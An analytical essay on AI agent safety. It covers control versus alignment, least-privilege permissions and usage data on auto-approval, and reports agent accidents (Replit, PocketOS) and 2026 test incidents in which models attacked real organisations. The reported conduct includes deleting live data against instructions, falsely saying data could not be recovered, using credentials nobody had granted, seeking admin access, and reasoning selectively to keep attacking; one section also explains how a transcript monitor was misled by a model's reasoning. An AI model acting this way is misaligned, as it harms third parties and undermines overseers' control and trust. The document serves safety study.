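In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a separate species with plans of their own. They argued that people can and should stay in control of AI, and have many ways to do so besides approving each action. These include audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs. Most of these belong to the software and organisations around a model.

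Critics objected to this reliance on outside measures. Researchers distinguish alignment, getting a model's tendencies to match what people intend, from control, keeping a system within limits even if alignment has failed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including the claim that control without alignment is enough to reduce the risk.

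Kapoor and Narayanan have since clarified how far the comparison with older technologies goes. They expect AI to change the labour market slowly, because companies must build products and reorganise their work before a new capability has much economic effect. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point out that attackers do not have to wait for these changes. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks.

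Kapoor and Narayanan call that last quality resilience, and prefer it to restricting access to capable models. Restriction relies on a single barrier, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Their main precedent is software that searches automatically for flaws in other programs. It has outperformed people for years and is free to download, yet it became an important defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, that teenagers could take major websites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

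The incidents of 2026, in which models under test reached real systems, led Kapoor and Narayanan to a larger revision of their view. That September, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argued that alignment alone cannot prevent such events and that extra money would do more good if spent on control. They think existing methods would have prevented the best-known incident, but they regard control of more capable agents as an unsolved research problem. They also concede that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and that it was too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

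The second admission weakens the case for relying on surroundings more than Kapoor and Narayanan seem to acknowledge. If a known precaution would have worked, access was the right thing to fix. But a precaution only protects people if companies take it, and a well-funded company failed to. A smaller company may be no more careful. A model that behaves well in badly arranged surroundings is therefore worth having, even for someone who expects better arrangements to prevent most harm. As a remedy, Kapoor and Narayanan propose legal liability for what a company's agents do and standards for how AI companies run themselves.

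In their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) allow for both kinds of protection. They favour a broad set of defences "of which alignment is only one part", and want resilience, which they consider the most neglected, to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when someone runs a model its developers cannot supervise.

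### Why this is not the tool-only view

Parts of the 2024 essay resemble the tool-only view. It compares trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. In both views, safety also depends on more than the model.

People who hold the tool-only view call the model safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think the question of its safety is incomplete until someone describes its surroundings. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would separately assess an email assistant that only drafts messages and one that can also send them, because a bad draft can do more harm if the assistant can send it.

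The difference matters most when the user means well. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to tidy up some old files, and the agent has permission to delete anything on the disk. Someone who holds the tool-only view would have no reason to worry, because nobody is malicious. Someone assessing the surroundings would flag the permission before the agent ran any commands. For them, connections and permissions are the main safety question, rather than details of how people use a harmless product.

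### Apollo's proposal

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research turned this idea into advice for governments and companies. They would have preferred to base the advice on capabilities and propensities, which are internal to the AI system, but in 2025 they judged that nobody understood these well enough.

Researchers disagreed about which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control. Two of the most authoritative lists both included deception and self-replication, but one added persuasion and offensive hacking, while the other added behaviours such as resisting changes to a system's goals. They also disagreed about what each capability consists of. Some doubted that a system would need to copy itself to survive and spread without human help.

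Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set thresholds that measured different things, and neither company defined them in terms of losing control. Anthropic had set one at the point where a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind used the point at which AI had substantially accelerated the development of AI. Separate thresholds also miss combinations of abilities that might be dangerous together even though each is below its own limit.

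Stix and colleagues therefore recommend working on deployment context, affordances and permissions, which people can change without settling any of these questions.

They advise deciding whether the setting and the use together make a deployment context high-stakes. A malfunction in such a context would do severe damage and could spread before anyone had time to respond, though it is not necessarily more likely there. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. They would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. In every context, they advise looking for failures that could spread from one system to another. For instance, an agent that only drafts purchase orders can do more harm than it appears to if another program automatically pays every correctly formatted order.

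The advice for affordances is to ask whether the task needs each one, consider everything it would make possible, and limit it accordingly. A system can use some affordances to gain others. For example, one that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords may be able to give itself more computing power or authority.

Stix and colleagues recommend following the principle of least privilege when granting permissions, and weighing each permission's benefits against the oversight that people lose. An agent with permission to run any code on a machine can act without its user knowing, so in practice the user no longer supervises it. They also advise preparing for future systems that might manipulate people into granting further affordances or permissions, and repeating the whole assessment at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

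The proposal's great advantage is that an organisation can start on it at once, but it still requires some assessment of the model's capability. Considering everything an affordance makes possible is manageable for a calendar but not for a shell, which can do almost anything a computer can. To decide which of those possibilities deserve attention, someone has to estimate what the model could do, and a newer model could make that estimate wrong.

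Stix and colleagues doubt that the approach will last. Restrictions make a system less useful, so commercial and military competition is expected to push organisations into granting wider access, including where the stakes are high. More advanced systems may also persuade people to lift the restrictions, or find a way round them. Stix and colleagues call the result a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could obtain, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong.

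The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They argue that most paths from that state eventually end in a loss of control unless people keep it in check indefinitely with safeguards, monitoring and emergency plans. The argument is theoretical, and they attach no probabilities to it. Their forecast of wider access is easier to accept, because it relies on the same pressures that Gwern described and is supported by agents already on the market.

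### Least privilege for a changing task

The first of the 2026 Singapore Consensus's ten principles for managing agents is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs. The rule is much older than language models. In conventional software, an administrator typically decides once what a program needs. But an agent may read a spreadsheet in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon, so a fixed set of permissions would have to cover both jobs all day.

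The Consensus instead ties permissions to the current task and adjusts them as the task changes. An agent that needs more access must get explicit authorisation and cannot rely on broad permissions granted at the start. The agent from the recipe example would have access to one folder while it renamed a file there. If its next job was to email the recipes to a friend, it would need new authority to send mail and would no longer need permission to change the folder.

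Permissions of this kind depend on barriers that software enforces. Anthropic's work on sandboxing, which the Consensus cites, explains why an agent needs limits on both files and network connections. If attackers hijack an agent that has a network connection, they can steal any private files it can read, which would be hard without the connection. If the agent also has no limits on files, it could alter system files and weaken the remaining barriers.

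Several parties share the work of making an agent safe. The developer should build in checks that run before each tool call, the organisation that deploys the agent should decide which actions need fresh approval, and the cloud company should supply isolated environments to run it in. This division is hardest to maintain when people download and run an agent themselves. Huawei's cloud division warned that OpenClaw, a popular agent of this type, runs directly on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent gains full control of the machine.

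Official guidance in Singapore, the United States and China supports least privilege or something close to it, but the Consensus notes that it is not yet an enforceable regulation. Agreement on the principle also doesn't show how much harm it prevents. A later section covers experiments that can test this directly by narrowing a model's permissions.

### Why neither factor has a fixed share

It is tempting to ask what percentage of safety comes from the model and what percentage from its surroundings. An example with invented numbers shows why this question has no general answer. Suppose a company can choose a weak or a strong model, where "strong" means more capable. Narrow access lets the agent read one folder, while broad access adds a shell, a network connection and an email account. The percentages are the chance of serious harm over a year:

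| | Narrow access | Broad access | Added by broad access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 points |
| Strong model | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
| Added by the strong model | 0.9 points | 18 points | |

The company that starts with a weak model and narrow access and ends with a strong model and broad access has added 19.9 percentage points of risk. Widening access accounts for 1.9 of those points, or about 10 per cent, if the company did it before upgrading the model, and for 19 points, or about 95 per cent, if it did it afterwards. The final risk is the same either way, so the share of the increase attributed to access depends entirely on the order of the two changes.

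To decide whether to connect an email account, the company needs to know how much risk the connection would add with the model it has. Averaging the two orders would assign 10.45 points to access and 9.45 to the model, but those averages would not predict the effect of any decision the company could make.

In the table, broad access multiplies the risk by 20 for both models, and using the strong model instead of the weak one multiplies it by 10 at both levels of access. These constant ratios come from the choice of numbers, and real systems may not show them. Propensity could also change the figures. A strong model that reliably asked before doing anything irreversible might have a much lower figure than 20 per cent, perhaps lower than a clumsy weak model's.

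Even so, in this example a strong model with narrow access is safer than a weak one with broad access, at 1 per cent against 2. If a company upgrades the weak model without reviewing its broad permissions, the figure rises from 2 per cent to 20, although nobody has given the agent any new access. Permissions that were reasonable for the old model therefore need to be reviewed when the model changes.

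### Access that nobody granted

The table applies only if narrow access stays narrow. A capable enough model might widen its access by exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, using a permitted tool in a way nobody anticipated, or persuading a person to grant more. The company would then be in the other column of the table without knowing it.

Let *g* be the chance that the strong model gets from narrow to broad access on its own, and suppose it is then as dangerous as if the company had granted that access. The risk under nominally narrow access becomes:

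risk = (1 − *g*) × 1% + *g* × 20%

If *g* is 10 per cent, again an invented figure, the risk is 2.9 per cent, nearly three times what the table shows. Once *g* passes about 5 per cent, the strong model with narrow access is more dangerous than the weak one with broad access, although narrow access is still far safer than broad access for the same model.

This also blurs the line between the model and its surroundings. The permissions someone has granted are part of the surroundings, but what the model can reach depends partly on its capability, and whether it tries depends on its propensity. A security team that lists only the permissions it has issued will underestimate the access of a model that can find others. Narrower access still helps to keep *g* down, because a model needs a first opening to exploit and fewer tools give it fewer openings. Even with no tools, the model still has one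 opening, which is the person who reads its output.

Much of the dispute over control without alignment is about the size of *g*. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, control can keep pace with more capable models, which would keep *g* small. If they are wrong and *g* approaches 1, the two columns of the table become the same for a strong model, and safety would depend on what the model tends to do. Models under test in 2026 reached systems that nobody had meant to let them access, so *g* is already above zero for at least some models in some settings.

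## What access deployed agents are given, and what ordinary accidents show

The previous section used invented risk figures for narrow and broad access, but real data exist on how much access people grant. Most come from Anthropic, which can observe how customers use its programming agent, Claude Code, and how other companies' software calls its models.

### Approving each command

At the start of 2026, Claude Code by default showed the user each action and waited for approval. Users could switch to full auto-approve, which lets every action go ahead without waiting for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often they did so in late 2025 and early 2026. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

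Anthropic interprets the rise as gradually growing trust. But anyone who completes 750 sessions in about five months is an unusually heavy user, and may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start. The published averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, although 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also takes time, so a user can stop a 40-minute job that is going wrong, but probably not a deletion that finishes in a second.

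By the summer, many users had stopped reviewing individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program, which could delete files or send data.

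Users who still received requests approved 97 per cent of them, as expected when most requests are harmless. But when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39 per cent of these plans. This supports the earlier suggestion, in defence of the tool-only view, that people can save time by reviewing plans instead of single commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment on how well people review commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

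The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have paid less attention. That does not easily explain the decline, because the stakes were equally low throughout a session. The tool-only view relies on people being free to ignore what a model writes. The result counts against this view because most of the testers approved the command even though they could have rejected it.

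Anthropic used the result to justify changing the default. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks each action. The classifier is designed to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. In the experiment it stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the remaining 11 per cent would still have gone ahead. Anthropic was promoting its own product, so there is reason for caution about the comparison, but the low human score does not depend on how well the classifier works.

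### What the logs can and cannot show

Anthropic's February study also examined 998,481 tool calls from other companies' systems. A tool call is a single request for software to do something. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented researchers from reading them. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Only 0.8 per cent of calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

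That last figure sounds small, but it amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and one job can involve hundreds of calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, the chance of at least one in a job of 100 calls would be:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so the chance would be lower in most jobs and much higher in a few. Anthropic cannot work out the true figure because it cannot reliably link separate calls into sessions.

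The logs also cover only one company's models, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic cannot tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether a person checked the result afterwards. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits.

The same deletion command could be reversible on one system and irreversible on another, depending on their backups and settings. A model developer's logs may not record these details, so it may be impossible to tell from the logs alone whether an action was irreversible.

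The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), led by Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge, examines products instead of usage. It covers 30 widely deployed agents and draws on public information and correspondence with developers. It rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user mainly watches. Chat agents were at levels 1 to 3. Agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 to 5 and gave users little chance to intervene during a task. Business agents were at levels 1 to 2 during design and levels 3 to 5 once deployed.

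Developers published much more about what their agents could do than about the agents' safety. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23 per cent responded, and only four gave substantive comments, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page. The ratings describe what each product allows, not how many customers use the higher levels or which accounts and files those customers connect.

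### Inside the companies that build the models

AI companies also give agents access to the companies' own systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) covered a company report on two models that Anthropic's staff used "heavily" for programming, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release one of them, Model 2. In earlier internal figures, from August to December 2025, the average number of staff interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

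Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes in about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing information, chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A third could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

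Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate the value of its classifier, so they can't be used to estimate how often such things happen. They do show that agents doing routine work had enough access to cause serious damage. In the billing example, nobody had told the agent to obtain administrative control, and only the check prevented it from doing so. This is a small case of a model widening its own access, the chance of which is *g* in the previous section.

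METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated whether a company could lose control of agents like these, and published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how staff used the models. The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing.

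METR's conclusion is about what could plausibly happen, not what has happened. The word "minimal" also limits the conclusion. A few agents running unnoticed would be a serious security failure, but would not meet Stix and colleagues' threshold for bounded loss of control unless they caused great damage that people struggled to contain. Even so, METR's finding is more informative than a test of the models' capabilities, their alignment or the companies' monitoring alone, because it considered all three together.

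*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes a debate at both companies about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. More than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models.

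Withholding a model protects against misuse by outsiders, which is the main danger under the tool-only view, but it does not limit the access that the company's own agents have. A withheld model that employees use to write code and run experiments may have more access than an ordinary customer would grant it.

### Replit's code freeze

An agent with ordinary access can cause damage by accident, even when its user means well and there is no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application by describing what he wanted to an agent from Replit, which also hosts its users' software. He wrote on X that he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Replit's chief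 executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

The agent could do this because development work and live data shared one database. The freeze was only an instruction, so it could not block a command. A separate development database would have limited the loss to test data, and Replit began separating development and live databases within days.

The model ran a destructive command during a freeze, then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered the database. A chatbot without access to any systems could have made the same false claim, and a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

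### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a programming agent made by a separate company and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found mismatched login credentials. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume.

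To do so, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The volume contained live customer data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

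Some reports, such as Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, relied on Crane's account. Railway, which had its own reputation to protect, provides a better check. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the command, the token found on the user's machine and the lack of any way to undo the deletion. His account differs from Crane's on the safeguards.

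Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that users could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that this option was not obvious and that Crane's token covered the whole account. Those three limits control where a token works. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for a separate login system for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. If Crane's domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database. Under least privilege, the token could only have changed domains.

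Crane and Abdelwahab also differ about backups. Crane said Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one command destroyed both. Abdelwahab said Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made backups appear unavailable. While they appeared unavailable, they were little help to a customer with people waiting at the counter.

A delay before deletion would have been the simplest way to prevent the loss. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted the data immediately. After the accident, Railway added the same delay to the programming interface, so the same command from the same model could now be undone.

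The model still made serious mistakes. It treated deletion as a fix for a login problem, used a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose, and did not check which environment the volume belonged to. In Stix and colleagues' terms, it had access without authorisation. A list of the permissions that PocketOS had knowingly granted would not have revealed the danger, because Crane did not know what the token could do.

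When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had broken every principle it was given. Crane treated this confession as evidence, but such explanations may not reflect what caused the agent to run the command. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code. Taken literally, the rule did not cover deleting storage through a hosting company. A careful engineer would have understood the intention, but a written rule gives weak protection when it depends on the model to interpret it correctly.

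### A television series and a syllabus

The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. This was the most widely reported accident of October 2026, but it may not have involved an agent. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the series from 22 November to 2027.

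TV4 denied that AI had deleted the edit of its reality series. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, and that its programme director said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the series again. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that the agent's intended task on the server had not been reported.

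No task or command is known, so nobody outside the companies can say whether a model was involved or what it did wrong. TV4's finding is stronger evidence than the anonymous claim because it comes from a named organisation that investigated the loss, though a broadcaster may prefer an explanation that attracts less attention. In either version, a working backup of the edit would have saved the series. This case should not count as an agent accident unless better evidence appears.

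Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a smaller, more straightforward case in November. Claude was asked to renumber pages and also deleted a year of lecture notes it was supposed to tidy. The job required permission to change documents, and a program that runs with its user's permissions can usually delete them too. With a backup the agent couldn't access, the mistake would have been only a nuisance.

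### What accidents can establish

The confirmed cases show that agents with ordinary access can do serious damage without a malicious user or unusual hacking skills. The Replit agent had a database connection, the PocketOS agent could read files and send commands over the internet, and the law professor's assistant could change documents. By Stix and colleagues' measure, all three accidents were deviations, far below the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control.

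News reports of accidents don't show how often they happen. The rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of jobs, and news reports provide neither, because people do not report the jobs that go well and many keep quiet about small losses. The television case also raises the possibility that some accidents people attribute to AI have other causes.

Anthropic reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the rates in ordinary use may be very different. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

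The accidents also do not show whether the model or its access was to blame. At PocketOS, any one of three changes would have prevented the loss: a narrower token, a delay, or a model that stopped to ask. The delay was the easiest to arrange, and Railway added it within days. But a better model would also have helped in other places where someone had left an overly powerful token in a file.

### Whether people are turning tools into agents

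Gwern predicted that people would take the human out of the process because waiting for a person slows the work down. The accidents are weak evidence for this, because every confirmed case began with a product that its maker had already designed to take actions. We can learn from them what can happen after a tool becomes an agent, but little about how many tools people turn into agents.

The usage data are much better evidence. Claude Code with manual approval is close to Karnofsky's "display" mode, except that the user can execute the command with one keystroke. Many users turned manual approval off, more experienced users did so more often, and Anthropic eventually stopped making it the default on several plans. According to Anthropic, business customers' employees who use auto mode propose about 25 per cent more code changes. Gwern expected this kind of benefit, although keen adopters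 may already have been more productive.

The data mostly cover programmers, who can test an agent's work more easily than a lawyer or a doctor can. Claude Code's statistics leave out people who only want a chatbot to answer questions, so they do not measure *c*, the share of all tools that people convert into agents. The data support the prediction for programming, where agents are most common, but do not settle it for other work.

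Auto mode partly follows Karnofsky's plan for dropping review gradually, because it replaces human review with an automatic check that Anthropic had tested. By contrast, a user who lets an agent run any Python program has dropped review for almost every kind of action at once.

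## Incident reports from 2026: models under test that reached real systems

Little is public about what the model wrote before most of the accidents above. Tests leave better records because developers save each command and the reasoning the model writes between commands. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed or confirmed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations.

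The tests were cybersecurity exercises, mostly capture the flag. The tester gives a model a harness, describes a fictional target and asks the model to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The aim is to learn what an attacker could do with the model, so testers switch off the classifiers that block hacking in released products. The testers did not intend to harm outsiders.

| | Internet access intended | Access that existed | What the models did | Who noticed | What the organisation concluded |
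|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | A connection left open by mistake | Attacked outside organisations while looking for the flag | Anthropic, up to seven months later | At first mainly an operational failure, later a failure of the models too |
| AISI | Open access, for downloading tools | The same | Targeted real people and a public software project | AISI's security team, within days | Its test design allowed behaviour that was also new |
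| Google | None | An unintended connection | Entered three organisations' systems, then stopped, according to Google | Not publicly clear | Gemini took the sites to be part of the test |
| OpenAI | None for many agents, apart from a controlled source of software | A connection that agents gained by defeating the isolation | Attacked the AI company Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | A failure of both security and alignment |

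### A connection left open by mistake

Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Each prompt stated that Claude had no internet access but didn't specify which systems it could attack. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and neither company knew.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. The review covered 141,006 of Anthropic's own evaluation runs, and by 24 July the company had found three incidents. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

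That review missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August while gathering material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and no other case of similar severity turned up.

### Four models and the signs of a real target

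Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without success. It then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, the model described the website and the 433 people in its user list as real. It still downloaded their data and deleted an account.

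In all four runs of this exercise, the model attacked the same company, and it never stopped on the grounds that the target was real. Anthropic later inserted questions at various points in the saved transcript. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, the model said yes 75 per cent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. In the terms used earlier, the model had treated an affordance as a permission. It assumed that a company it could reach was part of the exercise.

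Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Early in the run, it noted signs that it was connected to the real internet. It wrote that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

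Mythos 5 never seriously returned to the question. It spent most of the session trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after publication. The model got into a security company's live database through one of them. In its reasoning, it described the systems that installed the package as scripted parts of the exercise.

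The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The test environment shut down its target machine after 24 hours, before the model had finished. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica, attacked several neighbouring systems as if they were part of the contest, and got into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

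The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it got into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. Its reasoning never addressed whether it had authority to do this. The session ended only when the model ran out of tokens.

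### Anthropic's two readings

In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." The prompts had told the models they were offline, and such exercises often include realistic details, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic singled out Opus 4.7 as the only model that continued after learning its target was probably real. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped.

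A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models. Anthropic admitted that it had mostly relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It asked outside testers to keep exercises offline by default, check beforehand that the environment is sealed and that the task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen.

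It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," because an instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open. "You do not have internet access" only describes what the model can do, and would be false in that case.

In its full assessment of 9 September, Anthropic named the two faults. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. *Recklessness* means persisting with a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also now thought it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, since it had based them on what Claude wrote.

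Anthropic ran a test that did much to change how the Mythos 5 incident was interpreted. The company showed each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It had described the results as part of a simulation in 72 per cent and had not addressed the question in the rest.

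The gap probably overstates the bias, because the copies had to answer the question and had not read a prompt that stated there was no internet access. That false statement gave the model in the incident a legitimate reason to expect a simulation, but a weaker one after hundreds of results suggested it was not in one.

Anthropic also paused the saved transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might do so. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15 per cent, although the model had received no good evidence in between that it was in a simulation. It was also more willing to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Attempts to read the model's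 internal state gave weak support to these findings.

In July, Opus 4.7 drew the most criticism because it had continued after recognising that a company was real. By the September assessment, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, because Opus 4.7 had at least described its target accurately and seemed to have continued because it mistakenly assumed it had permission. The internal model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, since the model usually continued when Anthropic reran that part of the transcript.

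Ranking the incidents by harm gives yet another order. In July Anthropic had called the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its effects, because the model obtained several hundred rows of a real company's data. A model that makes a relatively innocent reasoning mistake can do more damage than one with a worse fault, depending on what it happens to reach.

Anthropic concludes that "these incidents would not have occurred had the environments been isolated" as planned, and also that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." These conclusions are compatible because the first concerns what would have prevented these particular attacks, and the second concerns what to expect of a model when somebody makes the next configuration error.

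### Training choices and monitors

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but it identified a decision that probably made the model worse. It had trained two versions. The first version's training included tasks with a genuine obstacle, where the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The second version's training left out those tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Safety tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

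Anthropic now regards leaving out the exercises as a mistake. Gwern argued that economic pressure affects how much people let a system do, but here a similar pressure affected what the model tended to do. A model that stops and asks less often is more convenient, and users may prefer it for the same reason they turn off approval requests.

The Mythos 5 case also exposed a weakness in one of the safeguards outside the model. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, designed to review transcripts after the event, on the record of the incident. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

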